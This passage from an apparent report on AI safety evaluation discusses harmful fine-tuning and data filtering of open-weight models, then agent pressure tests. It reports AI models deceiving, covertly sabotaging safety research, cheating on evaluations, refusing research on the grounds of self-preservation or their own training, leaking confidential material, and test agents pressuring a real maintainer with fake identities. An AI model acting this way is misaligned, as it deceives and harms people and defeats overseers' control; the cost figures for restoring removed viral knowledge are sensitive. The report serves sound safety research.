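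The formula may understate the growth, because random guessing would get a quarter of the questions right. If guessing counted as zero, accuracy in the example would be 40% for the small model and 80% for the large one, and the gap would double. But multiplying the two numbers assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on harmless questions. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, though the loss was smaller in larger models and refusal ablation caused hardly any.

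Few developers publish such figures. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning before release.

### A standard test of tamper resistance

The safety gap measures how much an attacker gains by removing a model's safeguards, but not how well a defence resists removal. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best defence lasted only several hundred when outsiders tested it. This is partly because a defence may withstand fine-tuning at one setting but fail at another.

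TamperBench searches for the attack settings that make a model most harmful. Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, trying 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. They kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, an attack could produce a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to help anyone.

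Every model, including five with added defences, scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 after the attack that damaged it most. That attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which builds jailbreaks into the harmful training examples. Ordinary post-training had no consistent effect on tamper resistance, since any change went in opposite directions in the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

These scores measure how harmful a model can become, but not how few training steps that takes. They also leave out the effort of finding the right settings. An attacker who didn't know those settings might need dozens of runs to match the result.

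### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training and unlearning both leave knowledge in the model for an attacker to uncover. If a developer removes the dangerous material before pre-training, the attacker has to teach it to the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights, trained on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords. This removed about 8% of the pre-training documents and did not reduce the models' general ability.

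The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best post-training defences could resist. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored none of their missing knowledge, but it quickly undid representation rerouting.

Filtering training data can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the models trained on filtered data answered well. Adding representation rerouting prevented this, but combining fine-tuning with the passages defeated every defence the researchers tried. They note that someone who can already find the right passage may gain little from the model.

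In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a retraining run of 10,000 steps costs about $50, if the attacker has suitable data and the skill to use it. The run uses 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth of what the model processed in pre-training.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, studied models trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of text. Developers usually release the weights of such models, and some have left viral data out of the training set as a precaution. The team trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences but barely changed their performance on other proteins, and its effect grew with model size. The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing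 proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones.

The table shows the compute and cost this took for proteins from unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. An exaFLOP is a million TFLOPs, and the costs are based on $4 an hour per chip.

| Weights in the model | Computation to recover (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 |
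| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–$1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–$15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–$79 |

Proteins from dangerous pathogens came back sooner. At 650 million weights they took only 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs.

Maiwald and colleagues think that the cost of recovery could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. As model size grew 20-fold, from 150 million to 3 billion weights, the cost rose roughly 30- to 80-fold. If that trend continued to 300 billion weights, recovery would cost between $10,000 and $70,000, enough to discourage a hobbyist but not a well-funded group. The evidence for such a long extrapolation is weak because it comes from a few small models, each trained only once.

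O'Brien and colleagues present filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard available, while Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it is not durable. These findings are compatible because O'Brien and colleagues compare filtering with other safeguards, while Maiwald and colleagues compare it with the resources available to an attacker. Neither study measured harm directly. The protein tests, for example, measure skill at predicting viral sequences and the effects of mutations, and nobody has established how that skill relates to danger.

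More precise filtering might make a removed ability harder to restore. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about one 30th. Another option is to control who gets the data. In the protein experiments, models learned little about virus families missing from their training data, so an attacker who couldn't obtain the sequences would struggle to restore the ability, but most of the sequences are currently public.

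### The same recipe, different results

Counts of steps or dollars make the effect of fine-tuning look more precise than it is. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on two popular collections of harmless instructions. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, and gave every resulting model the same 440 unsafe requests.

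Fine-tuning always made the models more compliant, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, two models trained with the same recipe complied with 73% and 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests. Even repeated tests of a single model gave different scores, and the spread was generally wider after fine-tuning than before. Raising the temperature made the Llama model more compliant on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral one. A researcher who compares two defences with one run each could easily mistake the effect of a random seed for a better defence.

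The content of the training data mattered even more. When Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the human answers with ones the Llama model had written itself, fine-tuning for the same number of steps did far less damage. A claim that a model withstands 1,000 steps therefore means little unless it also specifies the data.

Random variation between fine-tuning runs helps an attacker, who can fine-tune a model 40 times and keep the most harmful version, much as someone who sends 40 prompts needs only one to succeed. The worst run is therefore a better guide than the average over several seeds to what a deliberate attacker will end up with, though the average is more useful to a business that fine-tunes a model once for its own use.

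## How much pressure or rewording changes what a model does

All the measures so far assume that someone wants the model to misbehave. When nobody does, testers can instead raise the pressure of the situation, with deadlines, threats, rewards or obstacles, and see how much it takes to make the model break a rule. Some of these tests still report only a pass rate. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, put 24 models through 904 conversations in which behaving well had a downside, and found pass rates from 42.8% to 90.0%. Those figures rank the models, but they don't show how much pressure a model withstood before it failed.

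### A safe tool that never works

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) raised the pressure on AI agents in numbered steps. They gave the agents tasks in 979 simulated workplace scenarios covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gathering resources without permission). In every scenario, the agent has two tools that could finish the task. The researchers tell the agent that both would achieve the same result, but they forbid one and describe the damage it would do. Both tools are simulated, so the agent can choose the harmful one without having any dangerous skills.

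Every call to the safe tool returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault is in the underlying system, not in its own request. The agent can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool.

The agent then receives twelve pressure messages, each stronger than the last. All the messages in a run share one theme: time, money, scarce resources, threats to replace or restrict the agent, offers of more power, or hints that nobody is checking. The senders also rise in rank, from an automated notice up to the board. The agent gets up to 12 turns after the original task message and up to 12 more after each pressure message, so a run can last 156 turns. Only a call to the forbidden tool ends it early. If the agent declares the task impossible, the software sends the next message anyway.

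The main result, the PropensityScore, is the share of runs in which the agent uses the forbidden tool. Two other scores cover only those runs. Resilience is the average pressure level at which the agent first uses the forbidden tool, counting the original task message as level 0. Persistence is the average number of times it tries the safe tool before that. If an agent first uses the forbidden tool at levels 2, 4 and 9 in three runs and never uses it in seven others, its PropensityScore is 30% and its resilience is 5.

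The table shows six of the twelve models. The resilience and persistence figures come from runs in which the forbidden tool had an alarming name.

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless tool name | Resilience | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% | 2.5 | 1.9 |
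| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% | 1.1 | 1.5 |

These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash are still a useful comparison. Without pressure they looked equally safe, with failure rates of 3.6% and 3.7%, but by the end of the ladder one had failed in about an eighth of runs and the other in more than three quarters.

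Resilience is easy to misread because it leaves out every run that the agent survived. Gemini 2.0 Flash scores higher on it than Claude Sonnet 4, despite failing six times as often. One remedy is to count a run without a failure as level 13, one above the top of the ladder. The average is then

share of runs failed × resilience + share of runs survived × 13

which gives about 11.6 for Claude Sonnet 4, 9.7 for GPT-4o and 4.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. That order makes much more sense.

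The rise from the no-pressure figures to the full-pressure ones also combines the effects of pressure and repetition, because the no-pressure figures cover one round of up to 12 turns and the full-pressure figures cover thirteen rounds. If GPT-4o had a 4.7% chance of failing in each round and the messages had no effect, it would fail at least once in 1 − 0.953^13, or about 47%, of runs. It failed in 46.1%. The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash gives 39%, only half its observed rate, so repetition alone can't explain its rise.

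This probably doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's failures either, because scenarios differ in difficulty, which makes failures build up more slowly than the formula predicts. More than 90% of its forbidden calls also came right after a pressure message, and its explanations often mentioned the pressure. But any new message might prompt the model to decide again. A run with twelve neutral reminders in place of the threats would separate the effect of pressure from the effect of receiving a new message.

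### Changing the words and changing the facts

Sehwag and colleagues also ran the full-pressure test with a harmless-sounding name for the forbidden tool. For example, one tool's old name referred to forcibly gaining higher privileges, while its new name referred only to switching on direct access to some logs. The tool still did the same thing, and the instructions still forbade it by name and described the consequences, but o4-mini's failure rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

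Much of o4-mini's apparent caution therefore depended on alarming words in a tool's name. The models almost always answered correctly when asked whether they were allowed to use the tool, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain the result. Programmers tend to give tools bland names, so the higher figure may better predict how these models would behave with real software.

Rewording doesn't always have such a clear effect. Experimenters rewrote a handful of test prompts in 26 ways that kept the meaning and tried them on 14 models. Scores for honesty and persuasion moved in no consistent direction. The only change with a steady effect was presenting a situation as hypothetical, which made models, especially weaker ones, more inclined to flatter the user.

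A model ought to ignore a new name for the same tool, but it ought to respond when the facts change. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested whether it does. They took 351 multiple-choice dilemmas and added an update to each that made the normally safe answer harmful. Leaving a program on a file server alone is usually the cautious choice, for instance, but not if the program is busy encrypting everyone's files. Their measure is

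dilemmas where the model keeps its old answer after the update ÷ dilemmas it got right before the update

This is called the brittle safety rate. It measures how often models follow a rule too rigidly, whereas brittleness in this report usually means that a rule gives way too easily. Twelve models averaged 32.4%, compared with 15.1% on common-sense questions with similar updates. Accuracy before the update predicted this rate poorly. On dilemmas about scarce resources, every model scored above 90% before the update, but their brittle safety rates ranged from 13.7% to 90.0%.

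The models had mostly understood the update. In a sample of 121 incorrect written answers, ten of the eleven models acknowledged the update every time, and most of the answers rejected the necessary action regardless of the situation. Some dismissed the update as a trick. That suspicion has some basis, because a jailbreak often consists of a story in which the forbidden act has become the right one. A developer who trained a model to accept every such update would lower its brittle safety rate but probably make it easier to jailbreak.

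### Pressure from a company or a user

A business that deploys a model writes its opening instructions, which can push the model towards harm. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) wrote instructions for a sales assistant at five levels of commercial pressure. P0 contains no commercial aim. P1 asks the model to help customers find suitable products, P2 mentions sales targets and P3 tells it to maximise revenue. P4 makes revenue the only goal and tells the model to leave out warnings that might put a buyer off. They tested all five levels in each of 32 situations, such as selling supplements to someone on blood thinners. A judge model scored the conversations from 1 to 10, where 1 meant the assistant protected the user.

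Petrova and Burden classed a score of 7 or more as a catastrophic failure. At P4, Claude Opus 4.5 had no catastrophic failures and GPT-5.2 had a rate of 2%, while the other six models ranged from 17% to 41%, the rate for Grok 4.1. The average score was 1.08 at P0, and they report that harmful compliance was 504% higher at P4. That percentage is hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1, not zero.

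They also expected models to comply less when more was at stake for the customer, but found no sign of this. Five of the eight models complied somewhat more in the situations with the most severe possible harm. Those situations differed in other ways too, so severity may not be the cause.

P4 orders the model to omit warnings, so it differs from P3 in kind as well as degree. A model that omits them at P4 may just be following the order, but one that omits them at P3 has chosen that method itself. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) separates these cases by giving each of its 40 scenarios in two versions. In one, the agent reads that it must make sure an analysis comes out statistically significant, while in the other it reads only that a good result is likely to bring success. An agent that falsifies data in the second version does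 so without an order to deliver the result.

The sales assistants faced pressure from customers as well as from the company, because another model improvised the customer's side of the conversation. In one conversation at P0, where the company applied no pressure, Mistral Large made up an exchange programme so that a 19-year-old could hide a trip to Syria from their parents. The customer had asked for help with the deception.

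A fixed script avoids that problem. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, wrote four user messages for each of nine scenes and sent them to 60 models in the same order, whatever the models replied. In one scene the user insists that 5 × 9 is 54. In others the user wants a false doctor's note, or encouragement to quit their job and trade shares. In 22% of conversations in the first three scenes, and 34% in the six added later, models gave up the position Parikh thought they should keep. More capable models gave way less, with correlations of −0.64 and −0.69, but they were also newer, and the data can't separate the effect of capability from that of being newer.

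The scenes measured different things, because models gave way at different points in them. For the doctor's note, 94% of failures came in the first reply, before the user had applied any pressure. For the share-trading plan, all the failures came at the third or fourth message, and only these show models yielding as pressure builds. In another scene, about leaving nursing school to run an online shop, models gave way in 83% of conversations, often by warning the user twice and then apologising for the warnings, as many people would. Parikh picked the later scenes because models disagreed on them, so the overall rates don't represent ordinary conversations.

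Pressure can even reverse a ranking of models. For *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,532 tasks in pairs. Both versions in a pair have the same facts, but one adds pressure, a reward, a gap in supervision or a conflict between goals. An agent counts as deceptive if it misrepresents what it knows, for example by reporting that a download succeeded after a tool's output showed that the file doesn't exist. The table gives the share of deceptive runs for three of the nine models.

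| Model | Long tasks, neutral | Long tasks, with inducement | Coding, neutral | Coding, with inducement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | 47.8% | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 3.1% | 99.6% | 4.9% | 40.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.3% | 83.3% | 20.4% | 64.4% |

On long tasks, Grok 4.5 looks far more honest than Claude Opus 5 in neutral conditions, but less honest when there is a reason to deceive. On coding tasks, Grok does better in both conditions. A buyer who saw only the neutral results for long tasks would learn very little about how Grok behaves when it has a reason to deceive.

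### One conflict in eight forms

A low rate of harm can mean that a model refused to do harm or that it never reached the point of deciding. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) offer a way to tell these apart in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They study conflicts in which a model can preserve a goal from its instructions only by doing something harmful. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to create 252 conflicts and presented them through up to eight elicitation protocols, or ways of posing the conflict and collecting the answer.

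The simplest protocol states the conflict in a few lines and asks for a one-token answer, A or B. Before a model picks a token, it computes a raw score for each candidate, called a logit. The logit margin is

d = logit of the harmful answer − logit of the refusal

and, if those are the only two answers allowed, the probability of the harmful one is

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A margin of 0 means a 50% chance of choosing harm, a margin of 2 means 88%, and −2 means 12%. Testers can read the margin directly from the model, without sampling hundreds of answers or relying on a judge.

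The second protocol tests whether the model's choice predicts its next action. Jaipersaud and Creager inserted one of the two one-token answers into the text as if the model had given it, then asked for a tool call. In this narrow set-up, the model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the harmful answer and 3% of the time after the refusal.

The other six protocols used 94 of the conflicts and added features of real agent work. The results below come from one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

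| How the model meets the conflict | Harmful choices or actions |
|---|---|
| Fictional story, one-token answer | 37.5% |
| Same story, answer in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Same story, answer as a tool call | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, with the harmful action named as the only way to save the goal | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, relevant messages open, but the model must work out what to do | 25.4% |
| Mailbox, and the model must also find the messages | 2.8% |

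Adding a story shifted the model towards refusal. The new margin was roughly −7.5 + 1.1 × the old one, so a conflict with a margin of 5 in the short version (a 99% chance of harm) would have a margin of −2 in the story version (12%). Asking for a tool call instead of a sentence raised the harmful rate by 26 percentage points, although the goal, the harm and the story were the same and the pressure had not increased.

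To explain such changes, Jaipersaud and Creager sort the runs into three groups. The model may take the harmful action, refuse it and accept the loss of the goal, or do neither. They say it has reached a resolution if it does one of the first two. Then

harmful-action rate = share of runs that reach a resolution × share of those that are harmful

Imagine two models that each take the harmful action in 30 of 1,000 runs.

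| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | 30 | 30 |
| Refusal | 870 | 30 |
| Neither | 100 | 940 |
| Share reaching a resolution | 90% | 6% |
| Harmful share of resolutions | 3.3% | 50% |
| Harmful-action rate | 3% | 3% |

Model A usually reaches the point of choosing whether to do harm, and refuses. Model B seldom reaches that point, but does harm in half the runs where it does. If an upgrade helped B reach it as often as A without changing B's preferences, B would do harm in 45% of runs. This estimate is rough because the few runs in which B now reaches that point may be unusual.

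In the hardest mailbox, the real model behaved more like B. It reached no resolution in 84% of runs, and 2.8% of runs ended in harm, which is about a sixth of the runs that reached a resolution. By contrast, when the answer changed from a sentence to a tool call, slightly fewer answers reached a resolution (87% instead of 92%), but the harmful share of the resolved answers rose from 52% to 85%.

A "neither" label doesn't necessarily mean the model lacked the ability, since it also covers runs where the model took a safe alternative or passed the problem to someone else. The labels are uncertain too, because one of the researchers checked 30 mailbox runs by hand and agreed with the automatic judge on only 25. An error rate of that size could easily distort a figure as low as 2.8%.

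### Is a pressure level a unit?

Sehwag and colleagues wrote the pressure levels in PropensityBench by hand, and nothing guarantees that level 5 on one ladder is as hard to resist as level 5 on another, or that each step adds the same amount of pressure. On the time ladder, one component runs from a deadline more than six months away to one less than an hour away. On the money ladder, one component runs from a loss of a few percent of revenue to a loss of more than 95%. An agent at level 6 has also read the five earlier messages, so it may respond differently from an agent that starts at level 6.

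The levels do rank situations, much as the Beaufort scale ranked winds before anyone measured their speed. If one model usually holds out until level 8 and another until level 4, the first resisted longer on that ladder, but it isn't twice as robust, and its level 8 can't be compared with P3 on the commercial scale.

The relative strength of different pressures can differ between models and people. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) kept a business goal and a company rule fixed while varying the reason for breaking the rule. Models responded to most of the reasons much as people did, but they tended to stick to the rule when offered a personal gain, such as a bonus or promotion, that tempted the human participants. Adding a bonus to a test scenario may therefore put no extra pressure on a model, or may even reduce the pressure.

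One alternative is to measure pressure by its effect. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) uses the ratio

(1 − violation rate under pressure) / (1 − violation rate without pressure)

where a value below 1 means that pressure increased violations. But the ratio hardly distinguishes a large change in a rare behaviour from a small change in a common one. If violations rise from 1% to 10%, it is 0.91. If they rise from 50% to 55%, it is 0.90.

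Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, separate these cases much better, with a shift of 2.4 for the first rise and 0.2 for the second. For a choice between two answers, the log-odds equal the logit margin. They could serve as a true unit if a given pressure shifted them by about the same amount in every scenario.

Jaipersaud and Creager tested a similar idea. They had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms to score each goal's importance and each harm's severity. They then predicted the margin of every conflict by adding a fixed amount for the goal's importance and subtracting another for the harm's severity. This explained 56% of the variation in conflicts they had left out of the fitting, which is impressive for such a simple rule, but nobody has shown that it holds for other models or for longer tasks.

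Researchers can also look for the effects of pressure in an agent's written reasoning, though this doesn't always match what the agent does. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes a judge model that gives a high score when the agent mentions urgency, treats a strict rule as flexible or argues that success justifies breaking it. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) found that pressure often led agents to reason about scheming (secretly pursuing a goal their users don't share) without acting on it. In other runs, agents schemed without any sign of it in their reasoning.

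### Does a forced choice create the behaviour?

In PropensityBench, a model can finish the task only by breaking the rule, so a critic could fairly say that the test causes the behaviour it measures. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment in which models could finish the task honestly in most runs.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a forbidden shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to run short of credits, and the agent can either cut costs and request an extension or take credits from another team without approval. Eight versions of each task changed one condition at a time, such as whether anyone was watching or how much depended on success. The models took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

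The agents took the unofficial route in 4 of 210 runs (1.9%) when the official route was open and the stakes were ordinary. Blocking the official route raised this to 37 of 210 (17.6%). Telling the agents that success was critical did not change the rate, and adding an existential threat lowered it by half a percentage point.

The critic is therefore right that a blocked route matters a great deal, and dramatic language may matter less than the PropensityBench results suggest. But the two experiments don't contradict each other, because PropensityBench always blocks the safe route and then adds threats, while Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues raised the stakes only when the official route was open. An agent that can do the job properly has little reason to cheat, whatever the stakes. None of their eight versions combined a blocked route with critical stakes, so we can't tell from them what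 threats would have added.

Agents can also respond to a blocked route in different ways. In the credits task, GLM-5.1 took the other team's credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Official tools do break in ordinary work, so it is useful to know how an agent will respond. The 17.6% figure applies to such cases and is not the rate across all tasks.

Ruan and colleagues tried to avoid forcing the choice by designing 400 scenarios that an agent could complete without misbehaving. They found that giving the agent an explicit long-term goal increased scheming more than anything else they tested. But they kept only scenarios in which at least one model schemed, which inflates the rates. Human raters also gave the scenarios just 2.7 out of 4 for solvability, so some of the choices may have been more forced than the designers intended.

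A test that gives the agent no acceptable way to stop is harder to defend. In PropensityBench, GPT-4o gave up at about half of the pressure levels but received another message each time, so some of its failures may have come after it had already declined to go on. Kawarada and colleagues let the model refer the decision to a superior, as a sensible employee often would. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried something similar in a small follow-up with two Gemini models. With the official route blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When they added an approved way to report the obstacle, that fell to 4 of 18, and a simple reminder of the policy worked just as well.

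## From a staged test to what a model will do in use

Giving a model an approved way to report an obstacle can cut its failure rate by more than half, so a rate from a staged test belongs to the exact situation that the testers built. How often a model misbehaves in use also depends on how often such situations come up:

rate in use = sum over all situations of (share of uses in which the situation arises × rate of misbehaviour in it)

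Suppose a model sabotages its work in 55% of runs of a test scenario, and real users create a similar situation once in every 100,000 sessions. A service with 10 million sessions a day would have about 55 acts of sabotage daily. If the situation arises once in a billion sessions, the same service would have about one every six months. A staged test estimates the rate of misbehaviour in one situation, and usually nobody has measured how common that situation is in real use.

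### Searching for failures

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published on Anthropic's research blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for situations where leading models misbehave as agents. They devised deployments in which a failure would do harm, and had a second model play the users, colleagues and tools around the model under test. They read the transcripts, revised the scenarios and picked out the most striking failures. For three of the scenarios, they then held the setup constant and ran it 20 times per model, and GPT-5.5 sorted the transcripts by outcome.

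In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company. According to the records it finds, it objected to an experiment on ethical grounds and the project lead overruled it. Lynch and colleagues count it as covert sabotage if the model secretly changes the experiment and presents the result as genuine. They separately count the runs in which it interferes without permission but tells the team. The table gives both counts for six of the twelve models.

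| Model | Covert sabotage, out of 20 | Disclosed interference, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |

Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 sabotaged the experiment covertly. The other ten models did so in 0 out of 200 runs. Open interference was common, which means many of the models would override the team but not deceive it.

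### What 20 runs can show

Lynch and colleagues give a Wilson interval with each rate, which shows how far luck could have moved it. The interval contains every true rate p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors:

|observed share − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of runs. For 11 out of 20, solving this gives a range from 34% to 74%. If the observed share is zero, squaring both sides and dividing by p leaves

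p ≤ 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

so 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%, and 0 out of 200 with up to 1.9%. (The rule of three gives 15% and 1.5%, because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.) A simpler formula found in many textbooks uses the observed share instead of p under the square root. With no failures its margin of error is zero, as if 20 clean runs proved that a model never fails.

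The 1.9% applies to the average of the ten models, and any single model could still have a rate of up to 16%. A model that sabotaged one run in ten would show no sabotage in 20 runs about 12% of the time.

Small samples also make it hard to rank models. In another scenario, an agent finds signs that its company is about to publish a misleading safety result. Claude Opus 4.7 sent confidential material outside the company in 3 of 20 runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. But 3 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 36%, which overlaps with GPT-5.5's range of 0% to 16%.

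All these intervals describe what would happen if someone ran the same scenario again. They don't allow for mistakes by the judge, and they don't apply to other scenarios.

### Scenarios fitted to one model

More runs would narrow the intervals but would not make the comparison between models fair, because Lynch and colleagues developed the sabotage scenario mainly by trying versions of it on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody found the version that would make it fail.

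A made-up example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose two equally bad models each misbehave half the time in 5% of possible scenarios and never in the rest, with the 5% chosen independently for each model. A researcher tries scenarios on model A until one produces a failure. If each scenario gets enough runs to expose a weakness, 60 scenarios give a 95% chance of finding one. The researcher then runs that scenario 20 times on both models. Model A fails about 10 times, while model B has a 95% chance of never failing. In that case, the intervals are 30% to 70% for A and 0% to 16% for B, which don't overlap even though the models are equally dangerous. If the researcher had started with model B, the result would have been reversed.

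Gemini's 11 covert runs are real despite the search bias, which mainly affects how to interpret the results for models with zero covert runs. Opus 4.5's zero is more informative than most of the others because the team had tried to make that model fail and it still didn't act covertly.

Small revisions to a scenario can also change the result. In earlier versions of the leaking scenario, a human colleague played a more active part, and Opus 4.5 disclosed confidential information more often. In the final version, it disclosed none in any of its 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues want researchers to agree on fixed, shared scenarios that don't favour any developer's models.

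### Imitating ordinary work

AISI has tried to make its tests resemble real use more closely. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the researchers reproduced the tools and working patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 on safety research tasks that offered chances to do the work badly on purpose.

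The team found no confirmed sabotage. An automatic judge flagged a few transcripts, but the researchers read a sample and concluded that all were false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, though. Their stated reasons included objections to research that would reduce a model's tendency to preserve itself, and to taking part in their own training.

Those refusals also occurred in real work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to format some text for the study because the research involved deception. The team reports only two such incidents, but they are direct evidence that a behaviour seen in the scenarios also occurs in real use.

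A test with a realistic setting can still push a model towards certain behaviour. In the main scenarios, the model playing the user had instructions to look for misalignment and to convince the tested model that the task was against its interests. Souly and colleagues removed these instructions from a set of more ordinary research tasks. Refusals fell for Sonnet 4.5 and rose slightly for the early Opus 4.5, so the pressure had affected the results, but in different directions for the two models.

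UK AISI later expanded the suite to 297 scenarios and tested four newer Claude models. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* again reports no spontaneous sabotage, and almost no refusals by the two newest, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. The researchers also had each model take over a task that an earlier agent had begun to sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. These rates apply only when sabotage is already under way, as it could be when a model takes over another's unfinished work.

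AISI's results are consistent with Anthropic's, although they may look more reassuring. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only model that often sabotaged the experiment covertly, was not in either of AISI's tests. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 were in both AISI's later study and the Anthropic scenario, and none of them started covert sabotage in either. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did sometimes continue sabotage that another agent had begun.

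Misbehaviour found in tests of something else doesn't have this kind of search bias. AISI checked how often five models broke the rules while solving hacking challenges designed to measure their skill. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. Nobody had asked the models to cheat. Some searched for answers online, and others attacked systems unrelated to the task.

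With 475 runs per model, the Wilson intervals are about 6% to 11% for Mythos Preview and 11% to 17% for GPT-5.4, just narrow enough to separate the two models. The uncertainty is greater if several runs used the same challenge. The rates are also lower bounds, because the automatic monitor may have missed some cases. Hacking challenges encourage workarounds more than bookkeeping does, so these rates don't imply that an accounting firm's agents would cheat in a tenth of their tasks.

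AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability. It attributes differences in cheating more to training, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). In one run, a set-up error made the challenge impossible, and the model responded by running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems.

### When the targets were real

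In July 2026, some of AISI's test agents acted against real people. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking challenge. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. He refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

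AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the filters that block malicious activity, the challenge was close to impossible, and the instructions didn't rule out deceiving people. These unusual conditions make the 8% figure a poor estimate of how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use. But the incident gave researchers a rare chance to compare staged behaviour with a real case.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 similar simulated challenges in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

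| Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The behaviour was therefore not a fluke, and the model responsible for most of the real actions also did worst in the simulation. Like the 8%, the 60% is not a deployment rate, because every simulated run began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge.

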